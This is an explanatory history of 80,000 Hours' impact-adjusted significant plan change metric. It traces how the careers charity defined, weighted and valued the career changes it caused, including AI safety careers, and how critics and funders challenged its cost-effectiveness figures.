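# Impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPC): how 80,000 Hours measured the careers it changed

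## Counting career changes, 2011 to 2015

Impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPC) were the main measure of success at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, from October 2015 to 2019. Staff recorded each career change that a person credited to the charity, weighted it by how much extra good they expected it to do, and added up the results. Programmes that steer people into AI safety face the same measurement problem today, so the history of IASPC is relevant to how much to trust their figures.

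80,000 Hours started in Oxford in 2011 and is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that Peter Singer and William MacAskill describe in their introduction to the *EA Handbook* as a community of people who try to do the most good they can and use evidence to work out how. MacAskill co-founded the charity. In 2015 it advised graduates through an online guide and one-on-one coaching, according to its *Summary of our annual review May 2015*. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on careers that help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well.

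80,000 Hours tries to change people's careers, which is harder to measure than handing out bed nets. Most of the value of a changed career comes years or decades later, and the person has usually also listened to friends, read books and met other organisations. Counterfactual impact is what matters, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advice.

Maya, an invented graduate, plans a 40-year career in consulting that would do 1 unit of good a year. She reads the guide and goes into public health policy instead, where she does 5 units a year. If she would otherwise have stayed in consulting, the guide added 4 units a year for 40 years, or 160 units. This is a trajectory change, a lasting change of direction that would not have happened otherwise. If a friend would have talked her into the same move two years later, the guide added only 8 units,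 and the effect is a speed-up. In both cases Maya can truthfully say that the guide changed her plans. If the chance of a trajectory change is 25% and the chance of a speed-up is 75%, the expected gain is 46 units, of which 40 come from the less likely trajectory change.

Real cases are just as hard to sort. In *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (2016), 80,000 Hours considered its part in Raising for Effective Giving, which collects donations from poker players. Several founders had moved towards this work partly because of 80,000 Hours, but a similar project would probably have appeared anyway, later or with fewer staff. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that it had moved the project forward by six months, which it valued at about $270,000.

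### What counted as a plan change

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, from May 2014, contains the first definition of a significant plan change. A person had made one if the probability they gave to pursuing some mission, cause or next step had shifted by 20% or more, they attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible story about how it had happened. In practice, staff looked for the new information that had changed the person's mind. In their example of the smallest shift that could count, someone gave themselves a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school, then read an article and moved to 75% and 25%.

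In 2015, 80,000 Hours replaced this definition, and its *New definition of a significant plan change* lists three faults in the old one. First, a 20% shift in credence is hard to measure and does not match what people ordinarily mean by changing their plans. Second, read literally, the wording covered someone who went from 80% to 100% confidence in an existing choice, though staff said they had never counted such cases. Third, it confused causation with attribution. The medical school example has the second fault, because the reader of the article preferred medicine before and after, and had only become surer of it.

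Under the new definition, 80,000 Hours counted a significant plan change when a person reported that the charity had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would raise their lifetime impact. The person had to answer "yes" to a survey question, name their old and new paths, and say what kind of contact with the charity had caused the change. A change that only improved job satisfaction did not count.

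Moving from academia into politics counted, as did moving from mathematics to economics within academia, settling on a path after having had no idea, or keeping the same job but giving away an extra 10% of income. An internship in another field did not count if the person then returned to the original plan. Becoming more confident in a decision already made did not count either, and neither did changing one's view of which cause was most pressing without changing one's work or donations. During the year, staff widened the criteria by adding changes of degree course in September and lowering the donation threshold from 20% of income to 10% in October. The new threshold matched the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities.

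The new definition left judgements about causation to the person surveyed. 80,000 Hours treated its total impact as the number of plan changes multiplied by their average value. Staff tracked the number monthly, which was fairly easy, and left harder judgements about value to a separate evaluation every year or two. These included whether the new plans were really better and whether other groups would have caused the changes anyway. This division of labour is sensible if the evaluations take place and the average stays fairly stable between them. The monthly count doesn't reflect the size of a change, so Maya adds one to it whether the guide gained 160 units or 8.

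80,000 Hours did not carry out its next evaluation on the shorter schedule. Its *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) explains that the charity had not repeated the detailed exercise that year because the cost of a plan change had fallen and its expected value seemed to have risen.

### The first estimates

The 2014 analysis covered 107 plan changes up to December 2013. A survey supplied 58 of them, and the rest came from an evaluation of coaching, a blog post and the staff's own knowledge. Of the 107 people, 39 were "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours estimated that the group would give about £700,000 more to high-impact charities over the next three years because of its advice.

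About four-fifths of the £700,000 estimate came from the five largest donors' own forecasts. They expected to give £2.1 million and attributed £565,000 of it to 80,000 Hours. For everyone else, staff took a random sample of ten people, removed its one very large donor, and multiplied the remaining £37,000 of attributed donations by 3.5. A later survey, for the 2016 review of costs, offers a partial check. In it, 15 large donors credited 80,000 Hours with £676,000 of their giving from 2010 to 2016. That is close to the forecast, although the periods differ and the donors may not be the same people.

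The charity weighed these gains against £147,000 of spending and £233,000 in donations its team could have made in better-paid jobs, a cost of roughly £3,500 per plan change. The two sums add up to £380,000, but the analysis gives the total as £370,000 in one place and £350,000 in another. Staff were over 80% confident that the benefits justified the costs, and guessed that the benefits were worth one to ten times the costs.

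A second argument compared years of work instead of money. People change jobs about every four years, so a 20% shift in plans redirects 0.8 years of work, or 86 years across 107 people, compared with 13 years of work by the team. This calculation converts a change in someone's stated probabilities directly into years worked, and 80,000 Hours conceded that the 0.8 might not properly allow for what would have happened anyway. An earlier estimate by Nick Beckstead, a trustee, implied about £68,000 in donations per plan change, with a range from £4,000 to £1 million, though he had called the underlying figure highly speculative.

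Staff acknowledged that the answers might be biased, because many respondents supported 80,000 Hours and about a quarter knew the staff personally. Respondents might also underrate the chance that other effective altruists would have persuaded them soon afterwards. Staff concluded that they were more likely to have overstated their own influence than understated it, and raised the possibility of a randomised trial of coaching.

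In the survey that closed in March 2015, 85 people said that 80,000 Hours had significantly changed their plans, according to the charity's *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015). Staff removed 13 whom they had already recorded and 18 whose answers were too vague, which left 54. Other sources brought the total to 188 by April. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* puts the total at 453 by the end of December 2015, with 353 of them recorded that year.

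### Doubts about credit and cost

Criticism began in early 2013, before the first full analysis, when a writer named Jonathan posted *CEA does not seem to be credibly high impact* on the forum LessWrong. The post criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the parent body of 80,000 Hours. Jonathan saw no credible model of future impact and no data on which activities worked. MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, had said that 20–25% of those involved with 80,000 Hours reported changing or substantially rethinking their careers. Jonathan pointed out that this meant at least 75% had not.

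A service that changes one career in five could be good or poor value, depending on its cost and on how much the changes are worth, so that percentage is weak evidence either way. The complaint about missing data was stronger. A year later the charity still found it hard to tell which of its programmes had caused which changes.

MacAskill replied in the comments on *CEA does not seem to be credibly high impact* that Jonathan had overstated the number of research staff more than tenfold and had never asked for the impact calculation that MacAskill offered to anyone who wanted it. He agreed that outside criticism was vital to organisations that have no profit and loss to guide them. He had seen no convincing argument that a pound spent returned less than a pound of value, but he was wary of believing that one's own employer was the best charity one knew of.

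Rohin Shah's *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) illustrated the problem of shared credit with an example. Suppose that Alice does an extra $2,000 of good after contact with five organisations, each of which spent $1,000 on her. If she needed all five to act, each can correctly report a return of two to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to gain $2,000. Shah still wanted such charities to receive more money, and worried mainly that funders would later give them too much because of figures like these.

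Ben Todd, who led 80,000 Hours, accepted that credit could sum to more than 100% but argued that surveys could also miss real influence. In Todd's example, three people have chances of 10%, 80% and 90% of taking the Giving What We Can pledge, and an 80,000 Hours workshop raises each chance by ten percentage points. The third person pledges but says that a later talk by Giving What We Can would have persuaded her anyway, so 80,000 Hours counts nothing, even though it added 30 points of probability in total. Shah replied that the example worked because the effects were so small. If a local group raises a student's chance of pledging to 30% and she then pledges at a workshop, 80,000 Hours counts the whole pledge and the group probably claims a good part of it too. Neither had the data to show which pattern was more common. In 2021, Shah said the post's main weakness was that it did not demonstrate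 any of these problems in practice.

Another objection was to the definition itself. In December 2016, a commenter named Michael pointed out under the fundraising post *Why donate to 80,000 Hours* that the charity counted a gain when someone left earning to give for direct work and also when someone did the reverse. Both can be gains if each person moves to work that suits them better, but that needs evidence. Todd replied that most people were leaving ordinary careers, and that a switch between two good options might not count or would get a lower rating.

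Shah quoted an average cost of £1,667 per plan change and suspected that additional spending would produce far fewer changes per pound. A commenter replied that the 2016 average was about £300, that extra workshops produced further changes at about the same cost, and that the guide's fixed costs were now spread over roughly a million readers a year.

The two figures are calculated differently. The £1,667 is all spending up to April 2015, £313,405, divided by 188 unweighted changes. It excludes the donations that staff gave up by working there, which 80,000 Hours put at about £287,000. Including them would raise the figure to about £3,200. The £300 appears to be the cost per weighted change for a single year, since 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) gives £250 on that basis for January to November. The cost by November 2016 was about £380 when calculated on the same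 basis as the £1,667.

That is a steep fall, but a cheaper plan change is good news only if it is worth as much as the earlier ones. If a charity spends £10,000 to cause five changes worth 10 units each, then another £10,000 to cause twenty worth 1 unit each, its cost per change drops from £2,000 to £500, but its cost per unit of good rises from £200 to £500. Something similar but milder happened at 80,000 Hours. After October 2015, staff scored every change, old and new, at 0.1, 1 or 10 for its expected extra impact, so its published scores can be used to compare them.

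| | To end of 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan changes recorded | 26 | 74 | 353 |
| Average score of the new changes | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Spending to date per change | £5,661 | £2,665 | £1,088 |
| Spending to date per change, weighted by score | £1,177 | £974 | £821 |

The unweighted cost fell by 81% and the weighted cost by 30%. Even the unweighted fall is partly due to how changes were dated, because the 2013 column includes only changes already on record at the time, while the 2014 analysis placed 107 changes in 2011 to 2013. Staff scored the changes using their own judgement. Still, when someone later made a bigger change, staff moved that person to the later year, which should have raised the recent averages.

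The charity had reported in 2015 that the value of a plan change was rising, because expected extra donations per change had gone from £6,500 to £37,000. That increase came from one new large donor and one existing donor who had raised an estimate, so the typical change could still have been getting smaller.

In May 2015 the charity set a target of fifty plan changes a month by October 2016. It recorded over 200 that month, but by then it was no longer using the raw count to guide its work. 80,000 Hours (2016) explained in its annual review that it had begun rating plan changes in October 2015 to make it harder to grow by adding lots of small ones.

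## Weighting each change 0.1, 1 or 10, 2015 to mid-2017

From October 2015, staff scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10, based on how much better the new career was and how likely the person was to have found it anyway. Taking the Giving What We Can pledge was the standard example of a 1. 80,000 Hours gave a 10 to people who, largely because of its advice, went to work at a highly effective organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, began donating more than $100,000 a year, or became major advocates of effective causes. A typical 0.1 was someone who had moved to build "career capital" (skills, contacts and credentials to use later) but was less obviously focused on the most pressing problems.

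The formula for a given period is:

IASPC = 0.1 × (changes rated 0.1) + 1 × (changes rated 1) + 10 × (changes rated 10)

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists 728 plan changes weighted 0.1, 632 weighted 1 and 50 weighted 10 for the year to November 2017. Together they come to 1,204.8 points.

| Score | Changes in 2016 | Changes in 2017 | Points in 2016 | Points in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
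| 0.1 | 793 | 728 | 79 | 73 |
| 1 | 653 | 632 | 653 | 632 |
| 10 | 19 | 50 | 190 | 500 |
| Total | 1,465 | 1,410 | 922 | 1,205 |

The number of changes fell by 4% while the points rose by 31%. All the growth came from 31 more people with a score of 10, who added 310 points, while small declines in the other two rows removed about 28. Staff had wanted the ratings to have this effect, since the raw count would have made 2017 look slightly worse than 2016. But the result also depended on a few dozen judgements. If staff had given 30 of the 50 people a 1 instead of a 10, the total would have been about 935 and the growth would have almost disappeared.

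### How staff chose a score

Each week staff checked the new reports against the definition of a plan change and rated them, often after writing to the person for more detail. 80,000 Hours published two random samples of 30 changes from 2016, which suggest what separated a 1 from a 0.1. Both include people who took corporate jobs to build skills. These people got a 1 if they planned to work on one of the charity's top problems later, and a 0.1 if there was less evidence of such a plan. Staff treated policy jobs, data science and changes of degree in the same way. Maya, the invented graduate who left consulting for health policy, could have received either score for the same job, depending on what she said about her plans.

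The 10s depended more on a view about which work matters. Of the 32 changes that staff rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, 16 were moves to effective altruist organisations and three involved running effective altruist student groups. A donor who placed less value on building that movement would have scored many of them lower.

One of the highest-rated published cases is Michael Page, a lawyer who gave most of his income to charity and then joined the Centre for Effective Altruism. Page thought that without 80,000 Hours there was a 75% chance he would still be in law and donating, and a 50% chance he would still be doing so in five years. 80,000 Hours expected that he would have moved within one to ten years anyway, so much of the gain came from him moving sooner. The size of the gain also depends on how much better his new work was than donating hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A single score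 combined all these judgements, and readers of the annual total couldn't see which of them affected it most.

### Where the reports came from

In 2016, 30% of the points came from users' answers when tools on the website asked whether 80,000 Hours had changed their plans. Feedback forms from workshops and coaching supplied 29%, emails from staff to a small fraction of users 13%, an annual survey of newsletter subscribers 10%, and a permanent survey on the website 7%. Another 10% came from people who had joined Giving What We Can and said they had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours.

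Nearly all of this is self-reported, some of it very soon after the advice. More than 2,000 people attended a four-hour careers workshop in 2016, and a workshop for 30 people produced about three points right away. A form completed at that stage can record an intention, but not whether the person acts on it. Staff removed changes that later information disproved. 80,000 Hours could not count people who never answered a survey, which lowered the total. But the scale had no negative scores, so anyone who made a worse choice because of the advice did not lower the total.

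The totals also depended on how hard staff looked for cases. During 2016 they redesigned the surveys and sent them more often. They acknowledged that some of the year's growth came from finding a larger share of the changes, but did not estimate how much. In two months of 2017, staff made an extra effort to assess their impact and recorded 11 and 13 changes rated 10, when they would otherwise have expected about seven a month. Without those roughly ten extra cases, points would have grown by about 20% instead of 31%.

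A change rated 10 came on average about two years after the person first used the website, and 69% of the people rated 10 in 2017 had earlier been rated 1. When someone's score rose, 80,000 Hours moved them to the year of the rise. This avoided counting anyone twice, but it lowered the totals for earlier years and so raised the growth rate. The published total for 2015 fell from 327 points to 320 and then to 263, although the last figure also uses a year that ends in November. Reported growth from 2015 to 2016 therefore rose from 184% in one annual review to 251% in the next.

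Many of the people behind the new 10s had also done less so far. Staff estimated that 72% of the people behind the 2016 cases were already having an impact, compared with 40% in 2017, when more were starting graduate study. The number already having an impact therefore rose only from about 14 to about 20, while the number of 10s rose from 19 to 50.

### The "15-fold" return

In December 2016, 80,000 Hours told potential donors that it had a "15-fold" multiplier, meaning that £1 spent on its work would lead to £15 in donations to effective charities. It counted 115 people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge because of its work that year, or 0.13 pledges for each point it recorded. Giving What We Can valued each pledge at £58,000 in additional donations, after allowing for money people would have given anyway, people who drop out, and the lower value of later donations. By this estimate,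 each point led to about £7,500 in donations and cost about £500, including the donations staff gave up by working there, which made the return 15 to 1.

The points cancel out of this calculation. The 13% is 115 divided by 911, the points recorded from January to November, and the £500 is the year's cost divided by the same 911. The calculation therefore reduces to the value of the pledges, about £6.7 million, divided by a cost of about £455,000, and the result would be the same if staff had scored everyone else differently. It is cautious in one way, because it gives no value to the other 87% of the points. But it is not evidence that the scores were right, and it depends entirely on how many pledges 80,000 Hours caused, what a pledge was worth and what the work cost.

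To count the pledges, staff emailed new members of Giving What We Can who had heard of it through 80,000 Hours and asked how likely they would have been to pledge if 80,000 Hours had never existed. They left out anyone who would have pledged soon anyway. They also counted people who had said in a survey that they intended to pledge because of 80,000 Hours and then did so. As a check, 80,000 Hours noted that 5 to 10 people a month, or 60 to 120 a year, pledged after clicking through from its website. This suggests that the website was part of their route to pledging, but not that they wouldn't have pledged without it. Staff accepted that some pledgers might underestimate their chance of joining a couple of years later. They expected this error to be offset by pledgers whom 80,000 Hours had partly persuaded but Giving What We Can had credited to itself, though they had no data on the size of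 either group. If the 115 pledgers had on average a 40% chance of pledging anyway, the number of pledges due to 80,000 Hours would be 69 and the return 9 to 1.

The £58,000 is less certain. It was based on members who joined between 2009 and 2014, and about 75% of the money from pledgers came from the top 10% of donors. At those proportions, the other 90% would be worth about £16,000 each, so a group of 115 needs about a dozen very large donors to reach the average. 80,000 Hours thought its own pledgers were better than average, because they were more likely to log their donations and probably had higher incomes. A year later it used $60,000 per pledge, but said this might be a little high for new members and tried $20,000 instead. Giving What We Can later estimated the value of a pledge at roughly $15,000, and attributed the lower figure to changes in its methods and data. Replacing the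 original $73,000 (£58,000) with $20,000 reduces the return to about 4 to 1, and $15,000 reduces it to about 3 to 1.

The appeal also loosely described the £7,500 as donations to charities that GiveWell recommends, but only 54% of the pledgers' donations in 2016 went to those charities. Another 39% went to "meta-charities", which support or raise money for other charities and whose value is harder to establish.

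The cost estimate is easier to defend. Some of the 2016 changes came from earlier work, and some of the work in 2016 would produce changes later. Staff guessed that the second group was larger, so their estimate of the cost per point was probably too high. The weak part is the value of staff time, which 80,000 Hours changed in its 2017 review from what the staff could have donated from better-paid jobs to what other organisations would pay for such staff. That raised the total cost of 2016 to about $759,000 and would by itself have reduced the return from 15 to about 11.

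Assuming a 40% chance that each person would have pledged anyway, $15,000 per pledge and the higher cost, the return is about 1.4 to 1. The pledges alone may have covered the costs even on these fairly pessimistic assumptions, though not if Giving What We Can and the pledgers' friends deserve half of the credit.

Michael, the commenter who had objected to counting moves both into and out of earning to give, made a similar criticism under the appeal. He said the £7,500 figure depended on three assumptions: that people would not have pledged without 80,000 Hours, that they would not have done something equally valuable instead, and that a pledge was worth what Giving What We Can claimed. He had seen no compelling evidence for any of them. Todd replied that staff asked people whether they would have pledged anyway, and excluded those who would have. He added that people seemed to pledge independently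 of their choice of job, so pledging displaced little else of value. He found Giving What We Can's estimate of £58,000 persuasive and perhaps too low, since it ignored the chance of recruiting an extremely rich donor.

Another commenter asked how reliably people can say what they would otherwise have done, and expected them to give socially acceptable answers. 80,000 Hours agreed that this was hard for people to estimate. It said staff made a first assessment of the counterfactual when they scored a change, then studied the most important cases in depth, because the top 5% probably held much of the value. This is a reasonable way to estimate total impact, but it does little to make the 15-fold figure more reliable, because a pledge normally scored 1 and so would rarely be studied in depth.

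### How outsiders used the number

Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended a grant of $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours in May 2017. Nick Beckstead, who as a trustee of the charity had earlier estimated the value of a plan change, led the investigation and spot-checked documents on individual cases. He was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. Among those points, he mostly agreed with the scores of 1, but thought the 10s deserved somewhat more weight and the 0.1s somewhat less. If only half the points were real, the historical cost per point would rise from £472 to about £940.

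Open Philanthropy also found some of the charity's documents "salesy". It thought they gave 80,000 Hours too much credit and understated what other effective altruists had done, or would have done somewhat later. Many of the biggest successes seemed to have come from personal networking, which would be hard to expand with more money. Open Philanthropy still judged the work likely to be cost-effective, and it planned to ask about IASPC again when it followed up.

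In December 2016 it had recorded a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points in 2017, and a 33% chance of at least 2,400. The total of 1,205 fell short of both. At the end of the year staff added scores of 100 and 1000, which raised the 2017 total to roughly 2,400, so the result of the forecast depends on the scale.

The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group that spent the first months of 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, used IASPC more mechanically, assuming in its model of 80,000 Hours that one point was worth one Giving What We Can pledge. The group gave 80,000 Hours the money. Jacob L and Sittler, who had led the project, called its models "extremely speculative" in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*. They had picked the four charities on its shortlist partly on hunches about impact and partly because the charities would be interesting to model.

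Readers objected that the group had not tested how much its answer depended on the value of a pledge. One pointed out that, under the model, each 10 was worth more than $500,000 in donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which seemed far too much for a student who promised to become a major advocate. 80,000 Hours replied that a few very successful people could pull up the average, and that most of the 10s worked in areas it considered at least five times as cost-effective as malaria nets. The reader answered that it would then be better to estimate the value of those few people directly. 80,000 Hours agreed that this was mainly how it thought about its impact.

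Another reader had looked at some of the changes weighted 10 and thought a few were worth less than a pledge, so the model should have allowed for much more variation. A member of the group agreed. A commenter on *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision* understood the group to have started from a strong assumption that no organisation does an enormous amount of good, which counts against charities with very uncertain estimates. If so, treating plan changes as more uniform than they were could have affected the ranking by favouring 80,000 Hours. The group member expected 80,000 Hours to beat the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation on the shortlist, even with the correction.

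### The 2017 target

In November 2016, 80,000 Hours reached its goal for the year of tripling its monthly rate of points, at about 150 a month. It then aimed to triple the rate again, to 450 a month by the end of 2017, and to record 2,000 points over the year. Staff called this achievable but aggressive. They also decided to focus on "upgrading", which meant helping people who already knew the charity's ideas to make larger changes. Changes rated 10 had grown by only about 50% in 2016, while those rated 1 had grown by 360%.

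These two goals conflicted. Given the number of smaller changes staff recorded in 2017, reaching 2,000 points would have required about 130 changes rated 10, compared with 19 the year before. Such changes usually took one to three years to appear, so little of staff's work in 2017 could produce them in time. Many of the planned projects were better at producing changes rated 1.

The scale also gave staff a reason to prefer smaller changes. If a month's work could produce either fifteen pledges or one career change worth a hundred pledges, the pledges would earn 15 points and the career change only 10, the highest score. In the December 2016 appeal, 80,000 Hours had mentioned the argument that a 10 might be worth 50, but it considered the existing ratio reasonable. By mid-2017, staff believed that some 10s were worth about 100 times as much as a 1.

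In June, 80,000 Hours replaced the IASPC target with a target of 40 changes rated 10 over the year, and had recorded 50 by the end of November. It had already switched from workshops to one-on-one advice in February, which produced more points per hour of staff time as well as many more 10s. In the 2017 review, staff listed the original target as a mistake and said they could have foreseen some of the problems by thinking longer about their plans and metrics. They planned to set IASPC goals again after extending the top of the scale.

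## Larger weights, dollar values and AI safety careers, late 2017 to 2018

80,000 Hours added scores of 100 and 1000 at the end of 2017 because staff had come to think that the best changes rated 10 did at least a hundred times as much good as the weakest.

80,000 Hours also rescored earlier changes on the new scale. For 2016, the 19 changes rated 10 became 16 rated 10 and three rated 100, which raised the year's total from 922 points to about 1,200.

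When staff raised a score, they added the difference to the current year's total, so a change that went from 100 to 1000 added 900 points. The total for 2017 on the new scale was roughly 2,400 points, double the figure for 2016. About 900 of those points came from one person whose change staff had first recorded in 2016. Without that upgrade, the total would have grown by about 25%.

A total that depends on a few careers is accurate if those careers really account for most of the value. But because a single upgrade can then outweigh hundreds of smaller changes, the total is a poor guide to whether the charity's programmes improved during the year.

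### Donor dollars

80,000 Hours also valued plan changes in money, using a unit it called "donor dollars". The value of a change was the extra amount that 80,000 Hours' donors would have had to give to their next-best option, such as the Effective Altruism Community Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, to make up for the change not happening.

The estimate had to allow for four things. In an example with invented figures, donors would pay $600,000 for all of Maya's future work in health policy if she could do it today.

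- **Discounting:** the work comes later, when donors value it less, so they would pay only $500,000.
- **Opportunity cost:** she would have done $100,000 of good as a consultant, which leaves a gain of $400,000.
- **Counterfactual:** there is a 50% chance that she would have moved anyway, which leaves $200,000.
- **Drop-out:** there is a 25% chance that she won't follow through, which leaves $150,000.

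For the ten most valuable changes, staff drew heavily on a 2017 survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism. In most cases they also asked at least two people outside the charity for estimates. For changes rated 1, they valued a random sample of ten and applied the average to all 1,500.

| Plan changes up to November 2017 | Number | Average value | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable change (rated 1000) | 1 | $20 million | 36% |
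| Next nine | 9 | $1.7 million | 27% |
| Others rated 10 | 90 | $100,000 | 16% |
| Rated 1 | 1,500 | $7,000 | 19% |
| Rated 0.1 | 1,600 | $700 | 2% |

The total is $55.8 million. In a separate calculation, 80,000 Hours used $1.6 million as the average value of a change rated 100, so the values for ratings of 1, 10, 100 and 1000 were in the ratio 1 : 14 : 229 : 2,857. By the charity's own estimates, therefore, even the extended scale gave the largest changes too few points.

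The $7,000 for a change rated 1 is much lower than the $20,000 to $60,000 that the same review used for a Giving What We Can pledge. This is partly because staff meant a 1 to match the median pledger, while a few very large donors raise the average. The units also differ, since a donor dollar went to the funds that 80,000 Hours' donors preferred and most pledge money went to global poverty.

Staff put the value of the top change between $0.7 million and $60 million, with a 10% chance that it was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher. Moving that estimate from the bottom of its range to the top raises the total from about $37 million to $96 million. For five of the other nine changes, the low estimate was zero or negative.

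The top ten had realised only $10.2 million, or 29%, of their estimated value of $35.2 million. 80,000 Hours counted value as realised once a person had contributed work or money to one of its top problem areas. Most of the realised value came from the top person. The other nine had realised about $2.7 million, or 18% of their estimated value.

The $55.8 million was 29 times the $1.9 million that the charity had spent since it began, and 9.6 times its full cost of $5.8 million, which includes the good that staff could have done in other jobs. The 9.6 is the better figure because staff time was the charity's largest cost. Counting only what the top ten had already realised, the return was about 1.8 times the full cost, or less than 0.5 times without the top person. That is a harsh test for a charity that advises people in their twenties, but it shows how much of the return was still a forecast.

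Another estimate in the review was more useful to a donor deciding whether to give more. 80,000 Hours spent $65,000 in September 2017 and expected that month's work to lead to eight changes rated 10 within 18 months, at about $8,100 per change, or $42,000 including the opportunity cost of staff time. It valued the 10s newly recorded in 2017 at about $110,000 each, leaving out one that came from personal networking. That is 2.6 times the full cost, and the figure excludes the $20 million change.

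### What the scores meant for AI safety

Technical AI safety, research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, was the charity's largest focus in 2017. An appendix to the review for 2018 describes which jobs typically received each score. Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, could score 100. So could a management job at an effective altruist non-profit, or earning to give with a realistic prospect of making over $1 million a year. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety usually scored 10, as did an entry-level policy job in a pressing area.

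A score of 10 often meant that someone had roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a job that would earn a 100. Ten students rated 10 would have as many points as one established researcher rated 100, which is right if about one in ten succeeds. If only one in thirty did, the scores would overstate the students' value threefold. Staff thought the real chance was a little above 10%, and they deliberately scored uncertain plans below their estimated value. As a result, the average score tended to rise as people's careers advanced, even if 80,000 Hours did nothing more for them.

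Over half of the people who moved towards technical AI safety in 2017 had a similar history. They were in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew of effective altruism without being active in it. They read the charity's articles on AI safety, found the next steps more concrete than in other sources, and applied for one-on-one advice. Advisers then discussed with them whether the work would suit them, suggested reading, and introduced them to researchers. The AI article, which ended with an offer of help, had about 3,000 visitors a month, one or two of whom became very strong candidates for advice.

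By the end of 2017, more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming for technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, some of them at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One had published a paper on AI safety and three were working on papers. Across all fields, 60% of the people newly rated 10 that year were not yet having an impact. Half of these had not passed a first milestone, and most of that half had applied to a graduate programme but had no offer. The other half had started a degree or a well-paid job and were still building skills or savings.

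In 2018, 80,000 Hours raised its standard for recommending technical AI research, and fewer people made highly rated moves into it. The lower count may reflect better advice.

### How one AI policy case earned its credit

80,000 Hours (2019) gave Cullen, a Harvard law student, as an example of a change rated 100. Cullen already knew about effective altruism but was heading for corporate law, to donate from the salary, or for environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, where Cullen worked part-time while planning to join OpenAI after graduating.

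Cullen put the chance of being on this path without 80,000 Hours at under 5%. Staff thought that was probably too low, but still considered the chance small. They also allowed for the possibility that someone like Cullen would have reached an equally good job later, in which case the advice only saved time. Depending on the case, these adjustments could remove less than 20% of the value or more than 80%.

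If Cullen's move were worth 200 units, a 5% chance of it happening anyway would leave 190 units, and a 50% chance would leave 100. Nobody can observe the true probability. Cullen's estimate is useful evidence about Cullen's plans at the time, but weaker evidence about whom Cullen might have met at Harvard over the next two years.

Other people also helped Cullen, which raises the problem of shared credit that Shah had described. 80,000 Hours accepted that when a change needed two groups, each can claim all of it, even if one spent 49 hours on it and the other spent one. It also pointed out the opposite error, in which neither group can claim any credit because the other's help would have been enough, but it had found no better rule. The researchers who advised Cullen after McIntyre's introductions may have been just as necessary as McIntyre.

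### Runners-up and career rankings

In January 2018, a reader named Jan commented on *80,000 Hours annual review released* (Todd, 2017) that a job at an effective altruist organisation may have several strong applicants. Jan argued that if 80,000 Hours had not influenced the person hired, someone else would have done similar work, so the charity's impact was only the difference between the person hired and the next-best candidate.

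80,000 Hours replied that it compared a person's new work with what they would otherwise have done, then allowed for the chance that others in effective altruism might soon have caused the same move. Since a better job could double someone's impact or multiply it by ten, subtracting the old job would reduce the estimate by only 10–50%. This addressed the person's own alternatives, but Jan had asked about the other candidates. On that point, 80,000 Hours cited its survey, in which organisations highly valued additional staff even after allowing for the people they could have hired instead.

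Suppose Ana gets a job and does 100 units of good a year in it, compared with 20 in her old one. Ben, the runner-up, would have done 80 in the same job and does 50 elsewhere. Comparing Ana's two jobs gives a gain of 80, and comparing Ana with Ben in the new job gives 20. The full gain is 50, because together they do 150 units instead of the 100 they would have done if Ben had got the job. Jan was right that leaving out Ben overstates the gain, but counting only the gap between the two candidates in the new job can understate it.

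The size of the error depends on how good the runners-up were. Carl Shulman, another commenter, linked to an article in which 80,000 Hours had retracted its earlier view that replacement often made a person's impact negligible. Jan answered that greater uncertainty was no reason to drop the issue from the model, and that these organisations usually seemed to have several good candidates. Later evidence favours Jan, since many highly qualified people were failing to get such jobs by early 2019, according to Sebastian Oehm's *Getting People Excited About More EA Careers* (2019). The survey is weaker evidence, because the organisations were naming hypothetical sums for their own staff.

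Oehm's main worry was that committed graduates had come to prefer jobs at explicitly effective altruist organisations even when other careers might do as much good. In the comments, a reader also named Jan partly blamed IASPC, writing that "you get exactly what you optimise for". In the published examples from 2015, a move to GiveWell scored 10, while building skills at a start-up scored 1 or 0.1. A student group that took these scores literally would try to persuade everyone to plan to join an organisation like GiveWell, and would count each new plan as a success even if few of these people were hired.

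Kit, a former trader, thought this misread the measure. Kit pointed out that 80,000 Hours also gave high scores to academic, industry and government jobs, and argued that building skills should score less than direct work because it might never lead to any impact. Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours added that staff had no strict formula and judged the larger changes one by one. Only 25% of the top-rated changes involved work at effective altruist organisations, and nearly everyone rated 100 or more was already doing valuable work. Lempel said the quoted examples were out of date and that staff had never intended them as career advice.

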